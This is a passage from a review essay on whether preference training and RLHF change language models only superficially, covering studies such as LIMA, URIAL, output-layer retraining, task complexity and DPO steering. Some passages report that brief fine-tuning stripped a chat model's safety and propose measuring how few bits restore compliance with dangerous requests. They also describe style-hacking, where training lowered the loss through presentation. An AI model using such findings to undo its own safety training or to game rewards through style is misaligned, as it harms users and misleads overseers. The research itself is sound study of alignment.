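*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Pretraining supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning does, but most of them concern details that don't matter for a given task, while a reward carries information only about success. The essay predicts that reinforcement learning will work only from a strong base model, because a few bits could never teach a model a language from scratch.

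Tan and colleagues' memory tests support this emphasis on the base model. When training could also adjust the scale of the outputs, an adapter on a network with random weights stored as many random tokens as one on a pretrained network. A rank-1 adapter on an untrained network would therefore have ample capacity for 65,600 preference labels, but storing them wouldn't make the network an assistant.

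The Oxford Martin article offers a less favourable hypothesis, that a model trained on too few bits of information could become very good at what its rewards cover but improve little elsewhere. The article presents this as a best guess about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If it also holds for preferences, a model trained on a few kinds of dangerous request might not become careful in general. Counting the labels can't settle this, because the same 8 kilobytes could select a narrow habit or a broad disposition, depending on which the base model makes easier to select.

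If the signal is small, the update should therefore be small under both the shallowness reading and the targeting reading, so we can't use its size to choose between them. It is more useful to compare how much information is needed to reach a given level of performance with the base model and without it, which is the idea behind task complexity.

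## Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known claim about how much of an aligned model's ability comes from pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LIMA* that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, and alignment selects the kind an assistant writes. The researchers reasoned that if this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

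### A thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues trained Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, using supervised fine-tuning and no preference training. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

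Crowd workers then compared the model, called LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. The commercial models also started from different base models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of alignment from that of pretraining. The result supports the prediction better than it supports the hypothesis, because a thousand examples might be enough to produce responses people like even if larger-scale training teaches other things.

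A thousand examples also contain more information than one might expect. The responses total nearly 700,000 tokens. At about one bit per token, the estimate Thinking Machines uses, they contain about ten times the maximum information that 65,600 preference labels can carry.

Only 13 of the examples showed the model declining a harmful or malicious request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues found that it was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

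### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and aligned models token by token. They had an aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called the position *unshifted* if that token ranked first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower.

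Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The reported shifted share was 5–7% in three pairs of models. The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise a response or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted.

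Lin and colleagues see this as strong support for the hypothesis, but the percentages understate how much the responses differ. In a 200-token response, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 45 positions, and each of those choices affects everything after it. The method doesn't capture this effect because the base model always receives the aligned model's text. Once a response has begun with "I cannot", the base model will readily continue the refusal, though it might never have started one. Any two competent models should also agree to some extent, since grammar and context make many tokens easy to predict.

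The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either. Of the three aligned models, Llama-2-chat had been through both SFT and RLHF, and the other two only SFT. All three had similar shares of shifted tokens.

### Alignment with a prompt

If the base model already has what it needs to act as an assistant, a prompt might be enough to bring that out. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant and three example questions with carefully styled answers. The same prompt is used for every question. One example question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer expresses sympathy, explains why torture is wrong and suggests alternatives.

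They tested it on 800 ordinary prompts and 200 designed to provoke harmful responses. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety:

| Base model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Question in a plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL prompt | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | Official SFT and RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
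| Mistral-7B | URIAL prompt | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Official SFT | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | Question in a plain template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL prompt | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | Official SFT and RLHF | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The safety column is the most relevant to preference training. Ordinary examples, without the special styling or instructions, raised Llama-2-7B's safety score only from 1.57 to 1.97. URIAL raised it to 4.29, and a version with eight examples, including another about safety, raised it to 4.97. A prompt changes no weights, so the base model must already have been able to recognise many harmful requests and respond to them safely. This is good evidence that safety training can work by selecting behaviour the base model can already produce. It doesn't show that RLHF works only this way, and it cannot show how durable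 trained safety is, because a prompt only has an effect while it is present.

#### Where prompting falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark that asks a question and then a follow-up, with each response scored out of 10:

| Base model | First question, URIAL | First question, official fine-tuning | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, official fine-tuning |
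|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched fine-tuning on Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, but fell well behind on newer ones, especially on follow-up questions. Each of its examples has only one question and answer, which explains part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the officially fine-tuned model's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

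Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. With those settings, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first questions without examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

The examples seem to convey more than style. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with six examples and 6.25 with none. When Zhao and colleagues paired each question with the answer to a different question of the same type, which kept the style appropriate but made the content wrong, the model scored 5.49. It scored 6.98 when shown the answers without their questions, so style alone helped, but less than correct pairs did.

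These results don't prove that fine-tuning creates abilities. The official models were trained on far more data than fits in a prompt, possibly including preference data. When Zhao and colleagues gave prompting and SFT the same high-quality examples, up to 4,000, the two did about equally well on first questions, though SFT was clearly better on follow-ups. The base model may have some abilities that prompting elicits poorly.

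### Performance that keeps improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that most of the supporting evidence came from judgements of chat responses, where style counts for a lot. They used SFT to train Llama and Mistral base models on mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps to answer, and varied the number of examples. Scores followed a power law:

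P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The curve is much flatter for coding, where the same model's score rises from 33% with 100 examples to 40% with 10,000.

They also had GPT-4o classify the errors of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors had mostly stopped declining by 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept declining. They also report that total errors tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with r² of 0.98 and 0.93 on mathematics, but that difference means little because each figure seems to rest on only four models.

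In another experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using the LIMA judging instructions, it chose the LIMA model's response 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%. A judge can evidently reward a friendly, well-organised response even when the answer is wrong. If preference labels have the same bias, training on them may look superficial because the labels mainly reward style.

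Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim about knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised accuracy on direct questions about them to 65%, or 81% if the model had first trained on multi-step reasoning, so fine-tuning can add facts. But they tested a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which models learn their knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, whereas Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely".

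#### Does more data mean new abilities?

Steady improvement with more examples is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful is enough. It is less clear whether fine-tuning creates new abilities, because a model may also need many examples to select the right behaviour precisely. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes SFT on 1,000 examples that raised a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. It attributes this result to an ability already in the pretrained weights, and argues that later training cannot draw out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

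The second part is too strong if later training can add new information. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) more usefully suggests looking at the information that training supplies, whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. Examples that contain something the base model's data lacked may produce behaviour the model would not otherwise have shown.

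In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) argues that the hypothesis gets important intuitions right "for the wrong reasons". Lambert agrees that much of post-training (the stages after pretraining) draws out what a base model can already do. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. But drawing out abilities can take a lot of work. A few thousand examples can improve scores on chat evaluations without improving harder skills, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on many other reasoning tests.

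Lambert also points to the growing amount of computing used for post-training. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the computing used to pretrain its base model, and later projects have used larger shares. Lambert expects the view that post-training just draws out existing abilities to remain correct only for lighter training.

However, the amount of compute used in training reflects how hard an update was to find rather than how much information it contains. Most of the GPU hours in reinforcement learning go into generating and scoring attempts, and a long search can produce a very small update, as in the experiments that trained only 13 parameters. Lambert's main counterexamples also come from reasoning, while the same book describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style and "subtle human preferences", which is fairly close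 to what Zhou and colleagues proposed.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) similarly found that a minimal amount of SFT was enough to teach the small base model OLMo-2-1B the form of a solution, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave "superficial" a testable definition. A transformer processes text through many layers and ends with an internal state h. A final matrix W, the output layer, turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a change to W alone can reproduce. They froze the rest of the base model and trained the change, ΔW, so that

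(W + ΔW)h

gave token probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's. The aligned model was the only source of training signal, which kept other knowledge out. For Llama-2, the results were:

| Model | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful responses | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base with new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
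| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base with new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

A new output layer also reduced measured toxicity to zero, matching the chat models. Across both model sizes combined, it achieved 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but not for reasoning. In one of their examples, the base model with the new output layer set out the cost of some pastries step by step, as the chat model did, but added the numbers incorrectly.

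Results for other models were similar but less clear-cut. In Mistral-7B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the official aligned version, and the new layer produced only a quarter of the mathematics improvement.

The safety result is striking, but "superficial" here describes only the location of the change. The change itself is large, since Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, far more than a rank-1 adapter for the whole model. The new layer also depends entirely on the internal state it receives, so it can produce refusals at the right times only because the frozen layers already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This supports the targeting reading at least as well as the shallowness reading, because the base model had this distinction and alignment connected it to the output.

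Chen and colleagues' test of breadth was narrow because they trained ΔW on questions from the same four datasets that they used for testing. The training questions included 421 harmful requests from the collection that supplied the 100 test requests, so the output layer might do less well on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

The comparisons also show that an assistant's style can be separated from its refusals. Fine-tuning the 7B base model on the thousand LIMA examples, all helpful answers except for 13 refusals, increased harmful responses from 66% to 84% by teaching the model to help with almost any request. The URIAL prompt reduced harmful responses to 7%.

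#### Moving the correction to another model

Chen and colleagues then built a version of the correction that takes the model's highest token scores as input instead of its internal state. This let them move the correction between models with the same vocabulary. A correction learned from the 7B models reduced harmful responses in the 13B base model from 80% to 0%.

They also used the correction to repair a model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on a few examples that changed its identity raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. Adding the correction lowered the rate to 8%, while with the URIAL prompt it was still 93%. The correction uses only the model's token scores, so those scores must still have reflected the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even though fine-tuning had stopped the model from acting on it.

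### Task complexity

A change to a model can be small because it uses few examples, few parameters (as with LoRA), a short prompt or a new output layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) puts these on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input, possible outputs and a rule for scoring an output. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

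C(T at δ) = the smallest len(P) such that score(P) ≥ δ

A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it would need to understand language as well as do arithmetic. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) such that score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can use the model to reach the score δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks are complex on their own but need only short programs once a pretrained model is available.

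This definition leaves open how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and score instead of choosing thresholds.

#### Finding short programs

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so in practice one can only find a program that works and conclude that the true complexity is no greater than its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways:

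- **Data.** The program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Adapters.** The program contains the trained weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits per weight.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it places before each question.

They used the model to compress the text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and a token with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits. Examples that resemble what the model would have written therefore take very few bits to store.

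The program's length includes the Python script that runs everything, but not the standard software libraries the script calls. If the program uses an adapter, the length includes the finished adapter but not its training data, even if it was trained on 395,000 examples. Task complexity therefore measures how much one must add to the model, not how much data or computing it took to find that addition.

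#### The main results

The tests covered three base models, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, on mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation and instruction following. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. Adapting Olmo3-32B with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought it to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. In instruction following, all three models reached their maximum scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

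Even these small figures are mostly overhead. The script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits, not counting the prompt itself. If the 4,358-bit program ran a prompt, as most of the shortest programs did, its compressed prompt took only about 650 bits.

Each further gain requires a much longer program. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single image from a common research dataset. The last six points needed about 275 times as many bits as all the earlier gains, and even longer programs hardly improved the score. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, stored training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

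This largely reconciles the hypothesis with the evidence from Raghavendra and colleagues. A base model can be very close to a good score and still far from an excellent one, so a few examples can improve it a lot while more data continues to help.

Other results look different on the same scale. Updating only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the best ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read. Other researchers have compressed fine-tuning updates to about one bit per weight and taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight would still be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the compressed size of the whole mathematics training set.

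### What post-training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The base version of Olmo3-7B reached its best mathematics score with a program of about 5 million bits, and its best instruction-following score with about 25 million. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the scores. Scores also rose, with SmolLM3's best going from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. But the program length needed changed more, falling from roughly a megabyte or more to about a kilobyte.

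SmolLM3's mathematics figure is much higher than the other base model figures. Its score stopped improving only when the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Storing all 3 billion of the model's weights at 16 bits each takes roughly that much space, so the program probably contained a complete retrained model. A much shorter program should score nearly as well, because it could store the compressed training set, which takes about 30 million bits, and repeat the training. The megabyte figures for Olmo3-7B are a safer guide to the size of the change.

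Some of the shortening may also be specific to these tests. Both models were post-trained on training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this could partly explain the effect. If the weights already contain the information from those examples, a program doesn't need to supply it.

#### Superficial and substantial at once

Adding a few hundred bytes is enough to turn a base model that fails most word problems into one that solves most of them. Proponents of the shallowness reading can argue that almost everything needed must therefore have been in the model already.

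The same results also support the view that post-training is more than superficial. A base model that needs a megabyte of extra instructions to perform well is of little use to someone who only types a question. Post-training puts those instructions into the weights, which greatly changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses it, even if an expert with the right program could have obtained similar behaviour before.

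How much information post-training must put into the weights follows from a simple argument. Anyone who has the base model could first apply the post-training update and then run the short program that works on the result. The shortest program for the base model can't be much longer than those two steps together:

C(T at δ | base) ≤ C(T at δ | post-trained) + K(update) + a small constant

K(update) is the length of the shortest program that turns the base weights into the post-trained ones. If a base model truly needed 5 million bits to reach some score and the post-trained model needed 10,000, the update would contain at least about 4.99 million bits. That would be small next to a model of 7 billion weights, but 76 times the information in 65,600 preference labels.

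The measurements don't establish this, because they give only upper limits. Someone might still find a much shorter program for the base model. The experiments with 13 trained parameters make this plausible, although they started from a model that had already been through post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have shown only that post-training makes good performance much easier to reach with known methods.

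### Tasks that measure values

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" with it, to avoid confusion with AI safety research. The distinction matters because none of their three main tasks measures values or refusal. Even the instruction-following test checks rules such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. An Olmo3-7B with random weights reached 26.6% on it, because nonsensical text can still satisfy some of these rules. The post-trained models had undergone several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

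Extending the method to safety would require a carefully designed task. Suppose the score were the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A one-line program that always prints "I can't help with that" would score 100% without any model. The task would have almost no complexity to begin with, so the hypothesis wouldn't apply.

A better task would mix dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them, and reward the model for refusing the dangerous ones and helping with the rest. If all the requests were of familiar kinds, a short program might succeed by recognising a few phrases. The task would measure more breadth if it included unfamiliar subjects, other languages and long conversations. A short program could then succeed only if the base model already had a general grasp of harm for it to use.

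One could also measure the opposite task of getting an aligned model to comply with dangerous requests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related use, estimating how much easier releasing a model's weights makes a harmful task. If the shortest program that restores compliance were only a few hundred bits longer than the script needed to run the model, the model's safety would be easy to remove, regardless of the size or rank of the update that made it safe.

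## Where the change sits in the network and in the response

To find out how training produced a model's safety, researchers compare models before and after training, because measuring how easily someone could remove that safety doesn't show how it was produced. They examine the internal states to see where in the network the change happens, and the token probabilities to see where in the response it happens.

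### The steering account of DPO

The claim that DPO only steers a model starts from a short derivation. A model's output layer holds one vector, e_y, for each token y in the vocabulary. The token's score is the inner product ⟨h, e_y⟩, which multiplies e_y and the final internal state h entry by entry and adds up the results. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

log π(y | x) = ⟨h, e_y⟩ − log Z

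Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose people prefer y₊ to y₋ as the next token after prompt x. Both tokens share the same h and the same Z, so Z cancels:

log π(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x) = ⟨h, v⟩, where v = e_y₊ − e_y₋

DPO lowers its loss by widening this gap. If g is the gap in the reference model, the gradient with respect to h is:

∇L = −β · σ( −β(⟨h, v⟩ − g) ) · v

The factor in front of v is a single number, so each training step pushes h along v, and pushes harder when the model has not yet learned the preference. On this basis, Raina and colleagues describe DPO as a steering vector that moves internal states the same way for every prompt.

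The derivation is exact for one choice between two tokens, but v depends on the tokens. Contrasting "Sorry" with "Sure" gives a different v from contrasting "However" with "Yes". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that a common direction for all examples requires a further approximation. The derivation also applies only at the first token where two responses differ. After that, the preceding text differs between the responses, so h and Z differ too, and the gap between the full responses becomes a sum of terms with no single direction.

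A push of v on the final state h becomes a push of Jᵀv at an earlier layer, where J describes how a small change at that layer affects h. J depends on the prompt, so the same v can push the earlier layer in different directions for different prompts.

Training also changes weights rather than adding a vector to the internal state. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the two in one formula. A steering vector adds the same shift to every input, while a LoRA adapter adds BAh, which depends on the input. For a rank-1 adapter with column b and row aᵀ, the shift is:

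Δh = b(aᵀh)

A rank-1 update always shifts the output along b, but the size of the shift varies with the input. Unlike a fixed vector, it could therefore act strongly on a dangerous request and hardly at all on a question about baking.

A more basic problem with using the derivation as evidence of shallowness is that the same argument would imply that pretraining is shallow too. When a model learns to predict an ordinary token, the gradient on h is a combination of output vectors, as it is in DPO, because every model of this kind ends in the same output layer.

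### Is aligned behaviour an illusion?

Raina and colleagues also tested the steering account. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two conversation datasets and compared its final internal states on new prompts before and after training. Training shifted these states in nearly the same direction across prompts. The shifts' cosine similarity with the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, and the second singular value of the collected shifts was typically less than a tenth of the first.

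Raina and colleagues then manually moved the base model's internal states along the steering direction. This improved its alignment scores and reduced toxicity, but moving the states too far made the responses drift from what the prompt had asked. Subtracting the direction from the trained model's states made it behave almost like the base model again. They call the result a "behavioral illusion" and conclude that DPO teaches models what to say and not what to believe.

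The experiments suggest that a shared shift in the last layers accounts for much of what DPO changed in these models. But a shift with a cosine of 0.94 to the average shift still has a component at right angles to it that is about a third of the shift's length, and this component could contain whatever is specific to the prompt. Cosines also don't measure the size of the shift, which Raina and colleagues allow to vary between prompts. The experiments didn't compare DPO with SFT either, so the shared shift may be common to any training that gives a model an assistant's tone.

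The subtraction result is less surprising given that Raina and colleagues define the steering direction as the average difference between the trained and base states. The individual differences were all close to this average, so subtracting it from the trained states would nearly recover the base states. The same would happen after any training that produced nearly parallel shifts, however much the model had learned.

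The conclusion about belief doesn't follow, because none of the experiments measured belief, for example by checking whether the model's judgements about harm stayed consistent when it reasoned about unfamiliar cases. The geometry can't replace such a test, because if a model represented a belief as a direction in its internal state, a real change of belief would also look like a shift along one direction.

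### Swapping internal states between models

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) looked for the layers that matter to alignment by copying internal states from the assistant version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, a method called activation patching. For each of 80 response pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset, Chaudhury replaced the base model's state at one layer, let the remaining layers finish the computation, and measured the change in the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Swaps in the middle of the 16-layer network had large effects, and swaps near either end had little effect. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized and low-rank.

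The details give reasons to doubt this result. If each swap replaced the whole state, as the description suggests, swapping the last layer's state should almost exactly reproduce the assistant's output. A small effect there would mean that the assistant hardly differed from the base model on these pairs, and the large effect in the middle might then come from joining mismatched halves of the two models. The average gain of about 160 at layer 9 is also suspiciously large, since it would multiply the odds in favour of the preferred response by roughly 10^69.

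The supporting analyses are inconclusive. A regression to find the most important layers selected only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger changes there went with smaller gains. Four directions were enough to reproduce the full effect at layer 9, but Chaudhury took them from the assistant's internal states rather than from the difference between the models, so they may mostly describe what internal states normally look like. Their share of the variance is about 15% in the text but 98.6% in the accompanying table. Chaudhury also describes the assistant as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison may be weak evidence about preference training in particular.

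### Toxic features that remain after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the effect of DPO in more detail, using GPT2-medium, a small and fairly old model. They concentrated on its MLP layers. An MLP layer can be written as a sum of 4,096 pieces:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

Each k is a pattern the piece responds to, and each v is what the piece adds to the internal state. The function f is close to zero when the pattern is absent.

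To find the parts of the network behind toxic text, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of the network's internal states, to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then searched for the v's closest in direction to the probe. Several of these raised the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's state lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

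Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic v's barely changed, and weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But the internal state that reached the toxic pieces had shifted, so it matched their k's less well and activated them less. DPO had left the toxic features in place but bypassed them, and a further test confirmed that they could still produce toxic text.

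The shift came from small changes to many v's in earlier layers, but most of those v's had moved in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues explain this by the shape of f, which in GPT-2 is slightly negative for inactive pieces. Each inactive piece therefore adds a tiny amount of its v with the sign reversed, and thousands of these amounts add up to the overall shift.

So the change can be tiny in each weight and still extend across much of the network. Whether it counts as shallow depends on the definition. The change left the model able to write toxic text, but it wasn't a filter on the final output. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the changes small and spread out. This is a conjecture, since the penalty limits the model's outputs, not its weights, and a low learning rate could have the same effect. Avoiding swear words is also simpler than deciding when to refuse.

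In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to refusal. They generated artificial text from a formal grammar, which let them control what made an input unsafe. They examined how safe and unsafe inputs separate in the network's internal states and which weight changes cause the separation. Raina and colleagues, who cite the study to support their own argument, summarize its finding as a small "refusal filter" that hardly changes the internal states for harmless inputs but moves those for unsafe inputs sharply into a separate region.

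A fixed steering vector does not easily explain this finding, because it would move both kinds of input equally. As with Chen and colleagues' retrained output layer, a small change could be enough if the base model already distinguishes the two kinds.

### Six algorithms at the same rank

If low rank determined how training changes a model internally, preference algorithms trained at the same rank should have similar effects. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference algorithms on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families. Every run used rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices and a version of UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses.

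They trained linear probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using the internal state at the last token. The table shows how each algorithm affected this separation, along with the Llama model's score out of 10 on a chat benchmark, which was 6.33 before training:

| Algorithm | Separation of preferred and rejected responses | Llama chat score |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Improved most | 6.31 |
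| GRPO | Improved | 6.36 |
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 |
| SimPO | About the same | 6.62 |
| DPO | Reduced | 6.45 |
| ORPO | Reduced | 2.12 |

ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary SFT, badly damaged the Llama model. The other five scores are close together, but the internal changes differ. DPO worsened the separation but slightly raised the chat score.

Sinha and colleagues then looked at individual features with tools related to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, people can recognise what each entry means. All six algorithms kept most of the original features. DPO tended to rotate them into new directions, ORPO weakened them, and PPO and SimPO left them largely unchanged. The pattern varied by model. In SmolLM, ORPO didn't weaken the feature that it had suppressed in the other two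 models.

The rank of an update evidently doesn't determine its internal effect, but the study is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves. All three models had already been through instruction training, and most of the chat scores barely moved, so PPO and SimPO may have preserved the features because they changed the models little. The sparse autoencoders trained on only 200,000 tokens, or about 98 steps, so training ended before the learning rate reached its full value at step 100. Sinha and colleagues also describe their evidence as diagnostic. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

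The inspection studies also disagree about where the change is. Raina and colleagues found it concentrated in the last layers, Chaudhury found it in the middle, and Lee and colleagues found it spread across many layers. Some of the disagreement may come from what they measured. The effects of small weight changes in early layers can add up through the network, so the last layers may show the largest shift in internal states even if training changed their weights no more than those of other layers.

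### Style features and safety features

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) restricted preference training to adjusting labelled features so they could see what it changes. They froze the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and attached a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They then used SimPO on UltraFeedback to train a small adapter that strengthens or weakens the autoencoder's features at each token, based on the model's internal state.

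This restricted method reduced the preference loss about as much as full fine-tuning did, and on the 9B model it reached a lower loss (2.46 compared with 2.74). Fixed steering vectors did not reduce the loss adequately, which is direct evidence against a single constant shift being able to reproduce the effect of preference training, at least when applied at one layer.

Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to sort the features into categories. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concerned formatting, punctuation and structure. They then stopped the trained adapter from changing one category at a time:

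| Features the adapter could not change | Preference loss, 2B model | Preference loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, blocking the style features undid more than half of the improvement, while blocking the alignment features undid about 1%. Style also mattered more in the 9B model, though the difference was smaller. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" because the adapter reached a low loss mainly through presentation.

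The result supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, with two qualifications. First, a new 9B adapter trained without access to style features still reached a loss of 2.62, recovering about 96% of the original improvement. Style was the easier way to reduce the loss in that case, but not the only way. Second, UltraFeedback covers general requests, so it may offer few chances to learn about safety. A dataset of dangerous requests might produce a different balance between style and other features.

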